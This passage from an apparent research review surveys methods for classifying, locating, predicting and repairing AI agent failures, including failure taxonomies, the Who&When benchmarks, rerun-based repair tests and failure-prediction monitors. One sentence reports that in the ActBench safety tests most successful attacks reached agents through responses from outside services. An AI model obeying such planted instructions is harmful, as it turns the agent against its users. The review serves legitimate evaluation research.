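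The failure counts do not support the explanation that the induced list helped by warning the agent about its typical failures. In the one repetition where the researchers counted these failures, a judge using the induced list found 51 in the unaided runs, 48 in the runs guided by that list and 36 in the runs guided by MAST, though it may have missed some. Despite the difference in failures between the two guided sets of runs, the agent completed 35 repairs with the induced list and 34 with MAST.

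The cleanest test of the list's content used 133 questions about office documents. Both versions of Claude Code had the same checks and repair procedure, but only one had an induced list. The version with the list answered 69 questions correctly, and the version without it answered 59. The first got 20 questions right that the second missed, and the second got 10 right that the first missed. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in ten. When graders accepted numerical answers within 5% of the right one, the gap almost disappeared, with scores of 63.9% with the list and 63.2% without it. The test did not include MAST.

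### Choosing among five finished runs

For the third test, the researchers took five recorded runs of each task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, and had software pick the run most likely to have succeeded. They turned each category into either a question for a judge model or a simple check, such as counting retries. Another program learned which questions and checks best separated successes from failures, always leaving the task it would be tested on out of its training data.

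| Method | Terminus-2 | Claude Code | ForgeCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 61.8% | 57.5% | 81.8% |
| Judge model without a failure list | 71.2% | 61.2% | 86.5% |
| MAST | 68.5% | 69.0% | 88.8% |
| Induced list | 73.0% | 72.4% | 89.9% |
| Best possible choice | 77.5% | 80.5% | 89.9% |

The appendix shows that lists from the wrong domain did just as well, which weakens results that would otherwise seem among the strongest for induced lists. With a list from olympiad problems, the software chose correctly for 74.2% of tasks under Terminus-2 and 72.4% under Claude Code. Cutting the matching list from 44 categories to 5 made no difference under Terminus-2.

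The researchers also compared different kinds of text at matched lengths. The induced list and a prose summary both scored 72.3% at every length, while raw excerpts scored between 72.3% and 75.3%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the learned selection and its general checks, and the researchers say much the same. The test shows that signs of failure help in choosing between runs, but it gives little reason to induce a separate list for each system.

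### Short lists and forced audits

AdaMAST also proposes using a list in place of the traces it was induced from. Two models were asked to predict whether a run had succeeded, given either earlier traces or a list that AdaMAST had induced from those traces. On Terminal-Bench, the list did about as well as the traces while adding about 95 times fewer tokens.

However, the models did equally well without the list or the traces. The smaller model's accuracy, averaged over successful and failed runs, was 84% with no information about earlier failures, 80% to 82% with the list, and 82% to 84% with the traces. On TheoremQA, the list raised the smaller model's accuracy from 90% to at most 92.5% and barely helped the larger model. A short list can replace long traces with little loss of accuracy if neither helps much.

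How a model uses the list also matters, because using it as a grading checklist can make its verdicts less accurate. When models had to go through every category and cite evidence before giving a verdict, their accuracy on TheoremQA fell by 13 to 24 percentage points. They found real problems and predicted failure, even for runs that had recovered.

Together, the experiments support giving an agent or its designer organised feedback on failures. The evidence for deriving that feedback from the system's own traces is weaker. MAST was a weak baseline in some respects, because it was designed for teams of agents and most of these comparisons used single agents. A fixed list for coding agents might have closed the small gap. To their credit, the researchers included MAST, which was their own earlier work, and published the ablations that weaken their case.

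### Building a list by hand

Before AdaMAST, developers were already making lists of failures by reading their own traces. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, recommend that one domain expert write free-form notes on at least 30 traces, usually recording the first failure in each. The expert then groups the notes into categories and counts how many fall into each. After the first 30 traces, an agent can search a varied pool of about 100 traces for similar failures, and the expert accepts or rejects its suggestions until new traces stop changing the list.

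If a model proposes categories before an expert starts annotating, the expert may look only for failures that fit them. Husain (2026), in *Automating Error Analysis*, therefore recommends tools that update the list as a person annotates, and says that writing grading criteria before looking at any data is a common mistake.

In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) also recommends including apparent successes in the sample and having the annotator look for the first failure that changed the agent's chances of success. The annotator checks that failure by asking whether the later trouble could still have happened in the same way if that step had been correct. For the web shop, the wrong choice of module passes this check as a cause of the unfixed bug. But the dead server would have caused the timeouts even if the agent had chosen the right module, so a list that counts only the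 first failure would leave the server out. Jarmak allows extra labels for such details but counts only the first failure.

A hundred traces are enough to find common failures but not rare ones. A failure that occurs in 1% of runs has about a 37% chance of being absent from 100 randomly chosen traces. Relying on a single expert also leaves no way to measure whether a colleague would apply the categories the same way. Jarmak treats disagreement between reviewers as evidence that a definition needs work, and that check requires at least two reviewers.

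The evidence that the manual method improves agents is thin. Jarmak says the evidence consists of one observational study and one practitioner's method, with no controlled result, and that nobody measured whether 100 traces is the right number. Husain co-wrote the practitioner's method, so the guides do not support each other independently. He and Shankar also teach a course on the subject. Jarmak's list went through three versions before it captured the failures that dominated her project, but the published data omit the annotations, so readers can't check the counts.

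The MAST team and other research teams have used the manual method on a larger scale. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, experts built their list from the agents' logs, code, data and final reports, and a judge model then applied it to 800 runs.

Manglik and colleagues provide better evidence that a system's own traces are worth studying. In their system, some agents read a sample of traces and propose patterns, and others test each pattern against every trace. Experts who received the resulting reports improved an agent's success rate by 30.4 percentage points, compared with 16.2 for experts who had reports from the best alternative system. But both groups had reports drawn from the agent's own traces, and the reports contained findings rather than a fixed set of labels. The experiment therefore shows that the quality of the analysis matters, but it doesn't test whether a list drawn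 from a system's own traces beats a fixed one.

### Cost, change and comparison

Having a model read every trace becomes expensive for a company with millions of them. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a cheaper system that converts each step of a trace into numbers representing its meaning, groups similar steps, and uses a model only to name the groups from a few examples. Steps with similar wording may not share a cause, though, and Dar acknowledges that long blocks of code can distort the groups. Taxi also sorts all of an agent's steps, so someone still has to decide which groups are failures.

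Taxi also makes relabeling easier when a list changes. It keeps every published version of the list unchanged and stores it separately from the traces, so a developer can apply any version to old or new runs.

A list drawn from traces can also be shared across systems. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) built its list from errors that annotators had located in traces. A model explained each error and grouped the explanations in stages, and people then clarified the boundaries between categories. The researchers used the finished list to compare several frameworks, models and benchmarks. Because the list came from many systems, it left out some detail specific to each one but made them easier to compare.

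A team can keep the detail of its own categories by recording which shared category each one belongs to, as the researchers did when they matched AdaMAST's categories to TRAIL's. The web shop could use "wrong target module" when debugging its agent and count the same runs under "incorrect problem identification" when comparing itself with others.

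## Locating and repairing failures

The label "wrong target module" describes the failure in the web shop run, but the shop's developer also needs to locate, predict and repair such failures. Locating a failure means finding the decisive step, which researchers usually define as the earliest mistaken step whose correction would have made the run succeed. Here that is probably step 2, the plan to change the discount module. Predicting a failure means raising an alarm while the agent is still working, perhaps after the second timeout, and a monitor can do that without identifying any mistake. Repairing a failure means changing the plan, the agent's instructions or something else so that the agent completes the task.

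Locating or predicting a failure correctly doesn't guarantee success at classifying or repairing it. A method can find the decisive step in a failure but misclassify the error, and a monitor that predicts failures accurately can make an agent perform worse when it intervenes based on those predictions.

### Finding the decisive step

Most work on locating failures starts from Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. In each run, people marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. The highest accuracy in the original tests was 53.5% for identifying the agent and only 14.2% for identifying the step.

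Scores have risen since then. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, asked recent models the question directly. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Defa*, developed a more elaborate method, DeFA, and tested it on Who&When and on 300 text runs from *Who&When Pro* (2026), a successor made by planting errors in successful runs.

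| Runs | Model and method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Best original scores, 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, short traces | GPT-5.6 Terra, asked directly | 65.1% | 52.4% |
| Who&When, long traces | Claude Opus 4.8, asked directly | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Who&When | GLM-5.2, whole trace in one prompt | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| Who&When | GLM-5.2 with DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro | GLM-5.2, whole trace in one prompt | 67.4% | 69.7% |
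| Who&When Pro | GLM-5.2 with DeFA | 85.4% | 80.3% |

The figures for long traces are rough. The published percentages correspond to only 28 traces, so one more correct answer adds 3.6 points.

DeFA first maps which steps used the results of earlier ones. It then follows suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects, and picks the error that best explains the outcome. In one run, a team of agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. One agent retrieved a ranking at step 12, another overlooked the film *Demon Slayer* when comparing the lists at step 16, and the wrong count appeared at step 19. DeFA correctly chose step 16. When Deng and colleagues had DeFA make the final judgement without the links between errors, but changed nothing else, accuracy on Who&When fell from 52.7% to 40.2%.

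Failures are still harder to locate in long runs, as they were in the TRAIL tests. DeFA found the decisive step in only 17.2% of the Who&When runs with 33 to 130 steps, and many agents now take hundreds of steps.

Step accuracy also depends heavily on the benchmark. With the same model and simple prompt, it was 17.9% on Who&When and 69.7% on Who&When Pro. Who&When Pro's shorter traces probably explain some of the difference, and its planted errors may also be easier to spot.

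Zheng and colleagues found that small open models contain more information about the decisive step than their answers show. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the models' internal states. On short traces, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered correctly 12.7% of the time when asked directly, while a probe on the same model was right 47.6% of the time. Unlike the models, the probes had learned from labeled runs, so part of the gain may come from learning where annotators tend to mark mistakes.

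### Planted errors

When an error is planted in a run, annotators don't have to guess what caused the failure. For the Who&When Pro benchmark, successful runs were replayed up to a chosen point, an error was introduced, and the agents continued from there. *ReCast* (2026), which uses the benchmark, reports that only runs that failed because of the planted error were kept. The benchmark has 12,326 of these failed runs, drawn from 26 source benchmarks and 15 agent frameworks, each with a known decisive step and one of 18 types of error.

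But planting an error can leave marks that reveal it. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined the two text systems in the benchmark that record the agent's reasoning. They used a simple word-based classifier that read one step at a time, so it could not compare steps. It found the planted error in every run from one system, ALFAgent, and in 95% of the runs from the other. In ALFAgent, the recorded reasoning also stopped at the error in 310 of 311 runs, so choosing the last step with reasoning would nearly always find the error.

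Xu and Gao then trained small models on the ALFAgent labels. These judges scored 99.7% to 100%, about 41 points above GPT-4.1. When they added plausible reasoning after the error, the trained judges lost 31 to 99 points, while GPT-4.1 lost 4 and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9. Models that work from a prompt alone, as DeFA's do, are therefore unlikely to depend much on the cue that this addition removed. A high score from a judge trained on planted errors means little until someone has tested the judge on other failures.

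Which method looks best can also depend on whether the failures are natural or planted. AFTraj, another benchmark, contains both kinds. GPT-4.1 and a classifier that saw only the current turn each found 50.3% of its errors. The classifier found more of the planted errors (65.7%, against 48.1% for GPT-4.1) but far fewer of the natural ones (20.0% against 54.5%). This may be partly because the two kinds of error came largely from different types of task. The results on natural errors are more relevant to developers, whose own failures are natural. *LongRCA Bench* contains 1,140 natural failures in which people marked the responsible role and the decisive step, although these labels again depend on the annotators' judgement.

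### Locating without naming

On Who&When Pro, DeFA found the decisive step in 80.3% of runs but correctly named the type of error in only 41.0%. Other models and simpler prompts showed the same gap. Finding the right step can still be useful even if the error is misnamed, because a developer who reads that step may see the problem without a label.

A list of failure modes might still help locate a failure. AgentScope, the tool introduced in *Diagnosing with Insights*, turns each of its ten failure modes into a check that a language model applies to the relevant steps. In one check, the model compares an action with the purpose stated in the previous step and judges whether the agent chose a suitable tool and whether the action advances the task. A later stage selects, from all the violations, the one that best explains the failure.

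AgentScope's accuracy in locating the decisive step ranged from 25.4% to 77.8% on the short Who&When traces and from 22.4% to 34.5% on the long ones. On AgentErrata, a set of planted failures that its developers built, accuracy ranged from 28.4% to 54.1%, while GPT-5.1 without the tool scored 18.15%. Besides using failure modes, AgentScope converts the trace into a graph and summarises each step, so the comparison doesn't show how much the failure modes contribute. The scores measure diagnosis, and a correct diagnosis may not lead to a repair.

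A check for mismatches between purpose and action can miss a bad plan. In step 3 of the web shop run, the agent edited the discount module as it had planned, so the check would find nothing wrong. The judge would have to compare the plan with the bug report to find the problem.

### Testing a cause by rerunning the agent

The definition of a decisive step refers to a run that never happened, in which the agent got that step right. A judge who reads the finished trace can only imagine that run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that researchers should carry it out by restoring the agent to the moment before the suspected cause, changing only that cause, and letting the agent continue. Without this test, someone labeling a failure can't distinguish its cause from something that merely accompanied it.

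In ActBench, a set of safety tests for agents, 84.9% of the successful attacks that could be classified reached the agent through a response from an outside service. But 84.6% of all classified tasks delivered the attack that way, so the first figure mostly reflects how the benchmark's builders chose their tasks and is little evidence that such responses are especially dangerous.

A comparison that changes only one thing can establish more about why agents fail. In ChainSWE, a benchmark of successive software repairs, the starting code accounts for a gap in agents' success rates. They fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each repair from correct code, and 36.5% when they inherited the code from earlier attempts.

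Because a rerun can succeed by luck, Liao and Liang (2026), in *Repairs for Whom?*, measure a repair by its net gain:

net gain = chance of success with the new action − chance of success with the original action

Suppose the web shop's developer restores the run to step 2 and reruns it twenty times, ten with the original plan and ten with a plan to change the tax module. If the agent succeeds three times with the original plan and eight times with the new one, the estimated net gain is 0.5. Without the ten reruns of the original plan, the developer could easily mistake a useless change for a repair. If the original plan succeeds 30% of the time, an agent given a useless change still has a 66% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts and a 22% chance of succeeding at least twice.

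The rerun also has to start from the right state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. Copies restored from the same save always agreed with each other, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The save had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when a tool failed, and adding it removed every difference. The test used a fixed program instead of a model, and the program's final score never changed, so the effect on conclusions about real agents is unknown. Researchers can detect the problem by comparing restored copies with the original run as well as with each other.

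### Predicting a failure and preventing it

Predicting that a run will fail can save tokens even if the prediction doesn't explain why. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites a system that restarts unpromising runs and uses 14.6% to 20.4% fewer tokens, with false alarms in 5% of cases.

Agents fail more often on hard tasks, so a monitor that only recognised hard tasks would get a good accuracy score without detecting anything about the run. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) recommends comparing runs on the same task, and judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure.

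In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when software acts on accurate predictions of failure. They trained a small critic model to estimate whether a run would fail. Its AUROC was 0.94, so it would rank a randomly chosen failing example above a randomly chosen successful one 94% of the time. When the critic predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it retry, or added a warning to the prompt.

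On HotPotQA, whose questions require several facts, the model MiniMax-M2.1 succeeded on 64.0% of tasks by itself and on 34.7% to 38.5% with the interventions. GLM-4.7 lost 0 to 4 points. A critic with 23 times as many parameters predicted failures no better, and Vasudev and colleagues estimate that even perfect predictions would have added at most 4 to 8 points.

An intervention can rescue a failing run or ruin a successful one. The net effect is

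change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

where p is the agent's failure rate without help, r is the share of failures that the intervention rescues, and d is the share of successes that it ruins. In a pilot with Qwen-3-8B on 50 of ALFWorld's simulated household tasks, p was about 0.89, r was 0.12 and d was 0.56. The formula gives 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, a gain of about 4.5 percentage points. The intervention ruined more than half of the successes, but the agent had few to lose. With the same r and d, an agent that failed on less than 82% of tasks would have done worse.

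Vasudev and colleagues recommend running such a pilot before deploying a monitor. Across all 202 ALFWorld tasks, the best intervention did help, by 2.8 points. But the agent succeeded on only about five of the 50 pilot tasks, so the estimate of d is based on very few runs.

This study doesn't rule out that more specific feedback could help. The warnings told the agent that it would probably fail, but not what it had done wrong. The other intervention always undid the latest action, even if the mistake had come much earlier.

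### One guided change against three fresh starts

*Repair or Resample?* tests more specific feedback. Luan, Yu and colleagues ran 200 web tasks under each of three multi-agent frameworks, and 536 of the 600 runs failed. They had people label these failures to create the SymFail dataset. Its four categories, adapted from MAST, are breaking a task constraint, repeated or stalled progress, an unresolved problem during execution, and inconsistency between plan, action and outcome.

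The three annotators often disagreed, with kappas of 0.62 for the main category and 0.37 for stalled progress. All three chose the same step in 73.9% of runs, but they agreed on both the step and every category in only 39.2%. A fourth annotator made the final decision, which in 100 runs did not fully match any of the three original annotations.

The final labels are also hard to reconcile with those agreement figures. The figures imply that one category had at least 73% of the original main labels, but the largest category in the final version has 38%. The fourth annotator's recorded changes seem too few to explain the drop.

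To test repairs, the researchers built SymTrace, which records every model response and tool result in a run. SymTrace restarts the agents and feeds them the recorded responses and results up to a chosen step, checking that each request matches the record. From that step on, the models and tools run live, with the repair instruction added to the prompt. All repairs tested at the same step therefore start from the same history.

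Replay without a repair reproduced the original failure in 80.8% of attempts, compared with 68.0% for a complete rerun. The replay rate was below 100% because everything after the chosen step could still change. In one case, a request to Wikipedia succeeded in the original run but was refused in the replay. The chosen step also often came early. In 71% of runs, SymTrace reused only two or three recorded events, so the replay was close to a fresh start.

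SymTrace can't recreate an agent's effects on outside systems. If an agent placed an order before the chosen step, the replay supplies the old confirmation, but the order exists only if someone has restored the website's data. The researchers did not exclude such runs.

They then compared six ways of repairing the 536 failures.

| Method | What the agents received | Attempts | Failures repaired |
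|---|---|---|---|
| Last step | Replay to the last step, no diagnosis | 1 | 1.31% |
| Random step | Replay to a random step, no diagnosis | 1 | 3.73% |
| Critic | A new start with another agent's criticism | Up to 3 | 3.73% |
| Self-reflection | A new start with a request to find their mistakes | Up to 3 | 4.29% |
| Full rerun | A new start with no feedback | Up to 3 | 6.90% |
| Guided intervention | Replay to a suspicious step, with guidance for its symptom | 1 | 20.15% |

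The guided intervention repaired 108 failures, compared with 37 for the full reruns, and did best under all three frameworks. It uses a different instruction for each failure category. If progress has stalled, for example, the agents see the repeated actions and the unfinished goal, along with a request for an action that makes progress.

Some of the other repairs were luck. When Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each, 85 of the 162 reruns failed, so outcomes can change in either direction without any repair. In one task, the agents had to find how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023. They never obtained the weather records, but a full rerun produced the accepted answer of 30% from general historical patterns, and the grader counted this as a repair.

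The experiment is good evidence for the combination of step, evidence and category, but it doesn't show what the category adds, because the random-step method lacked both the suspicious step and the guidance. Any request to reconsider might have worked at the suspicious step, or the category's instruction might have helped at a random one. The researchers acknowledge that they tested the choice of step and the guidance together.

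The other baselines, self-reflection and the critic, were also at a disadvantage because they worked from the failed final output, while the guided method's judge examined the steps. That judge and a set of rules chose the suspicious step and its category during the run, so the 20.15% does not measure the value of SymFail's human labels.

### Which agent has to carry out the repair

A repair that works for one agent may not work for another. Liao and Liang took failed ALFWorld runs by Qwen2.5-7B, generated several possible changes to single steps, and compared ways of choosing the best change. Choosing based on the agent's own reruns gave a success rate 71 percentage points higher than choosing at random. Using reruns of the larger Qwen2.5-14B instead reduced that gain by 25 points.

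Even twenty reruns of the larger model per candidate were only about as useful as one rerun of the agent itself. One reason is that a stronger model often succeeds without the repair, so its reruns can't show which change the weaker model needs. But the loss was still 17 points in runs where the larger model also struggled, and in some cases the two models clearly did better with opposite repairs.

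An improved version of an agent can be even worse at choosing repairs for the original. When Liao and Liang trained the 7B model on successful repairs and used the trained version to choose repairs for the original, performance fell by 55 to 60 points. Developers who update an agent should therefore recheck old repairs before relying on them.

Reading the trace was also a poor substitute for reruns. On a set of ALFWorld failures where changing one step could help, a judge model did 53 points worse than the agent's own reruns, partly because the trace did not show what was inside closed containers. When the researchers told the judge what the containers held, it usually found the right action but chose the best step in only 47% of runs, and it still did 19 points worse than the reruns.

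Even the best place to intervene depends on which model continues the run. The 14B model's reruns pointed to the same step as the 7B model's in 32% of cases, while two halves of the 7B model's own reruns agreed in 62%. At a given step, the models mostly agreed on what to do, because one action was usually best for all of them. In the WebShop simulation, where no action was best so consistently, another model's choices were less useful.

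These agents were small open models, and each repair changed one step. On a customer service benchmark, where choosing carefully added only 10 points, a substitute model lost just 3. The results still give reason to treat a "decisive step" as partly a property of the agent. A label such as "planning failure" might carry over between agents more easily, but Liao and Liang did not test failure labels.

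### Explanations for people and lessons for later runs

Developers often want to improve future runs rather than rescue an old one. To do this, Deng and colleagues passed DeFA's diagnoses to Trace2Skill, which turns lessons from past runs into reusable instructions. Agents learned from one set of 100 spreadsheet tasks, then attempted another 100. Replacing Trace2Skill's own analysis of failures with DeFA's raised the success rate by 6 to 15 points in four comparisons. Each diagnosis combined a location, an explanation and a type of error, so the gains can't be credited to any one of them.

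In *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*, Joshi (2026) tested explanations of a coding agent's failures on ten software developers and ten people in other jobs. Each participant examined three failures, one as a raw trace, one with an explanation from a general-purpose model of their choice, and one with a report from Joshi's system. The report included a label from a five-category taxonomy, a diagram of the run, a written explanation and recommended fixes.

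| | Raw trace | General-purpose model | Joshi's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers: time to understand | 8.4 min | 5.2 min | 3.0 min |
| Developers: root cause accuracy | 42% | 68% | 89% |
| Developers: quality of fix, out of 5 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Others: time to understand | 12.8 min | 7.1 min | 4.2 min |
| Others: root cause accuracy | 18% | 52% | 76% |
| Others: quality of fix, out of 5 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 3.8 |

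The differences are large, but the label may have contributed little to them. Eighteen of the 20 participants volunteered that the diagrams were very helpful. The reports also recommended fixes, so participants could repeat a recommendation when Joshi asked them for a fix. Two experts rated the proposed fixes, but the study does not report rerunning the agent with them.

There were only 32 failures, all from one agent, and they were partly artificial. In 18 of them, the agent reached its iteration limit without making progress. Joshi had set that limit as low as one or two in some runs, which makes the cause easy to find and the fix obvious. The paper is also inconsistent about its categories, listing one planning failure in a table but later putting planning failures at 43.8% of the total.

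### An experiment on the label alone

All these studies changed several things at once. The AdaMAST comparison of labels with raw excerpts came closer to isolating the effect of the labels, but it used both to redesign teams of agents rather than to repair particular runs.

Researchers could test the label itself on recorded failures of one agent. For each failure, annotators would choose the decisive step, describe the evidence in plain words, and assign a label. The researchers would then restore the run and continue it under each test condition.

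| Condition | Where the run resumes | Message to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| No message | Chosen step | None |
| Random step | Random step | A request to reconsider |
| Location only | Chosen step | The same request |
| Evidence | Chosen step | The request and the evidence |
| Evidence and label | Chosen step | The request, the evidence, and the label with its definition |
| Evidence and wrong label | Chosen step | The request, the evidence, and another label with its definition |

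Comparing "evidence and label" with "evidence" measures how much the label helps. Comparing "location only" with "random step" does the same for the location, and "no message" shows how often the agent succeeds by chance. If a wrong label helps as much as the right one, the benefit probably comes from the longer message or from the general suggestion of a mistake. Giving the agent the labeled message at random steps too would show whether a label helps only at the right step.

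The evidence must not reveal the label. For the web shop, the evidence could be "The bug report concerns sales tax, and the agent has not opened the tax module." The label would be "wrong target module", defined as "The agent changes code that does not contain the fault." This evidence is so close in meaning to the label that the label might add nothing. It might add more when the evidence is spread over many steps.

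The researchers should rerun each failure several times under every condition, with the same number of reruns per condition, using the agent that will use the repair. They should treat the failure, not the rerun, as the unit of analysis. With 536 failures, a gain of five percentage points would mean about 27 more repairs, which a single round of reruns might not distinguish from chance. They should also send the messages in some successful runs, because a monitor will sometimes raise a false alarm, which may lead the agent to abandon a good plan.

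If the label adds nothing to the evidence, a team could still use it to count failures, but an automatic repair tool wouldn't need it. Labels might help developers even if they don't help agents, since a familiar label can remind a developer of a fix that worked before. Szopinski and colleagues suggest a two-group experiment that could test this, provided both groups of developers get the same steps and evidence and only the labels differ.
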